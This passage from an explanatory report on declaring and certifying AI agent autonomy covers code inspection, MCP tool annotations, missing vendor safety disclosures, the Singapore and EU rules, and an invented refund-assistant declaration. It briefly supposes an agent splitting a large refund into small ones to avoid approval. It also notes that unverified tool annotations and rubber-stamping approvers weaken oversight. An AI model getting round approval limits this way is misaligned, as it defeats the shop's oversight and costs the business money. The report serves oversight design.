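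Agents on business platforms are also difficult to certify. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see or control the other's part. HubSpot could certify Breeze as sold, but the customer decides which trigger starts the agent. A certificate for the platform would therefore have to limit those choices or exclude them.

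Even a valid certificate can make two agents seem more different than they are. Feng and colleagues consider the risks of an L5 agent that can earn money alone similar to those of an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. The risks are especially similar when the approver clicks without reading.

### Code inspection

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper approach that doesn't involve running the agent. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They rated each application on its possible actions, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily someone can observe it.

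Some evidence of an agent's autonomy is easy to find in its code. AutoGen, for example, has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. The researchers gave seven of the ten applications the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which means that their agents never consult the user. They did this without running the code, so there was no risk that an agent would do damage.

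The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But kappa was only 0.30 for the actions an application could take, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. Anyone listing the actions an agent can take without approval needs this information.

The setting for human input can also mislead. An agent set to "always" ask may continue by itself after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work unsupervised.

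Code inspection is better evidence of configured autonomy than of actual autonomy. A reviewer could find within minutes that a "copilot" has its approvals switched off, but couldn't tell from the code whether a model will split a large refund into small ones. Most buyers can't inspect the code, because 23 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined were fully closed source.

### Tool annotations

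The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and 20 of those 30 products supported it. Since March 2025, tool providers have been able to attach four yes-or-no *annotations* to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems.

A program can use the annotations to decide when to prompt the user. It might run an order lookup marked "read-only" without asking but show a warning before deleting a file. According to the project's own account (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the standard treats a tool with no annotations as if it had the riskiest ones, though programs vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

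Nobody verifies the annotations, so a provider can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, calls every annotation a hint and says programs should never base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers.

An honest annotation can also be unhelpful. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a refund arguably just adds a payment to the shop's records. So an honest provider might mark the refund tool as non-destructive, even though the shop can't easily get the money back. A tool that searches emails may be harmless by itself but dangerous in a session with another tool that can send the results to a stranger.

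If the shop trusts the provider, it can use annotations to choose which prompts to show. They are a poor basis for a declaration because they describe individual tools rather than what the agent will do with those tools. As of March 2026, no MCP program displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so the clerk wouldn't have seen them.

### How little vendors publish

Buyers can't make up for these weaknesses by reading vendors' test results, because vendors publish few. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 fields, or 56%. Across all the information they looked for, they found nothing public for 17% of fields.

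Safety information was missing for 66% of the fields for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products, so it was more often missing for the products that tend to act with less user involvement.

The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 products had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a *system card* (a developer's report on a system's safety and testing) that covered the agent rather than just the underlying model. The distinction matters because the same model can power both a copilot and an autonomous agent. HubSpot reported that Breeze had undergone a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but gave neither the method nor the results.

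A vendor may have run tests that it didn't publish, and some will have published more since the end of 2025. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, but these cover general matters such as guardrails and outside testing, so a complete set doesn't prove that an agent keeps to its declared level.

### What current rules require

Some laws restrict what a vendor may call its system. Other rules cover what the vendor should explain to users and how it should test the system.

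Singapore's framework is the most direct. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

As a baseline, IMDA wants users to know what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what they themselves are responsible for. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' levels. At the degree with the most involvement, a human reviews and approves every action, as with a coding agent that makes its own plan but asks before every command.

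The May revision also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A clerk who approves 200 refunds in two seconds each is probably not checking them, even if the assistant requests approval for every one. The revision also calls for change management, so that small modifications don't have large effects elsewhere in a complex system.

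In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos set its agent's autonomy for each kind of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was practical. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works with the employee who asked, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An employee learns much more from these rules than from the label "L3", though the case study doesn't report how often the agent follows them.

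The EU AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree but doesn't define numbered levels. In the passage that Cihon and colleagues quote, AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act's most relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* partly by what the provider states in its instructions and sales materials. An advertisement can therefore help determine what the system must be suitable for. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that explain the system's capabilities, limits and arrangements for human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand those limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. A conformance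 test with an upper limit of 1% could be one such measure.

These duties don't apply yet, and a shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk when they do. So for most everyday agents, vendors will declare a precise level of autonomy only if they choose to or if buyers require it in the contract.

### A declaration for the refund assistant

A useful declaration is specific enough for a tester to prove it wrong. For example, "handles refunds intelligently" is too vague to disprove, but a tester can check whether an agent "never pays more than $50 without approval".

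The refund assistant acts as an autonomous agent for small refunds and as a copilot for large ones, so declaring one level for the whole product would mislead the clerk. The declaration below names the actions instead. The product and its results are invented.

| | Refund assistant, version 4.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Does without asking | Reads customers' emails, looks up orders, pays one refund of up to $50 per order, and sends a standard reply |
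| Needs your approval | Any refund above $50, a second refund on the same order, and any reply that promises something else |
| If you don't answer | Leaves the request unpaid and continues with other emails |
| Cannot do | Change a customer's bank details or its own limits |
| Does not check | Whether the photograph shows the product in the order |
| Stop | "Pause" prevents new payments and replies, but payments already at the bank will go through |
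| Undo | You can restore order records. You can request the return of a payment, but may not get it. You can't recall an email. |
| Test results | Handled 91% of 200 test emails correctly without help. Made no unapproved payments in 300 trials that called for approval, which puts the upper limit at about 1%. |
| Requires a new test | A new model or tool, a change to the instructions, limits or approval settings, or any unapproved payment in real use |

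The clerk doesn't need to read all of this every morning; a short version of the first two rows beside the start button would be enough. The manager needs the last row most, because she can raise the limit to $100 on a busy afternoon, and the 300 trials don't show how the assistant behaves at the higher limit.
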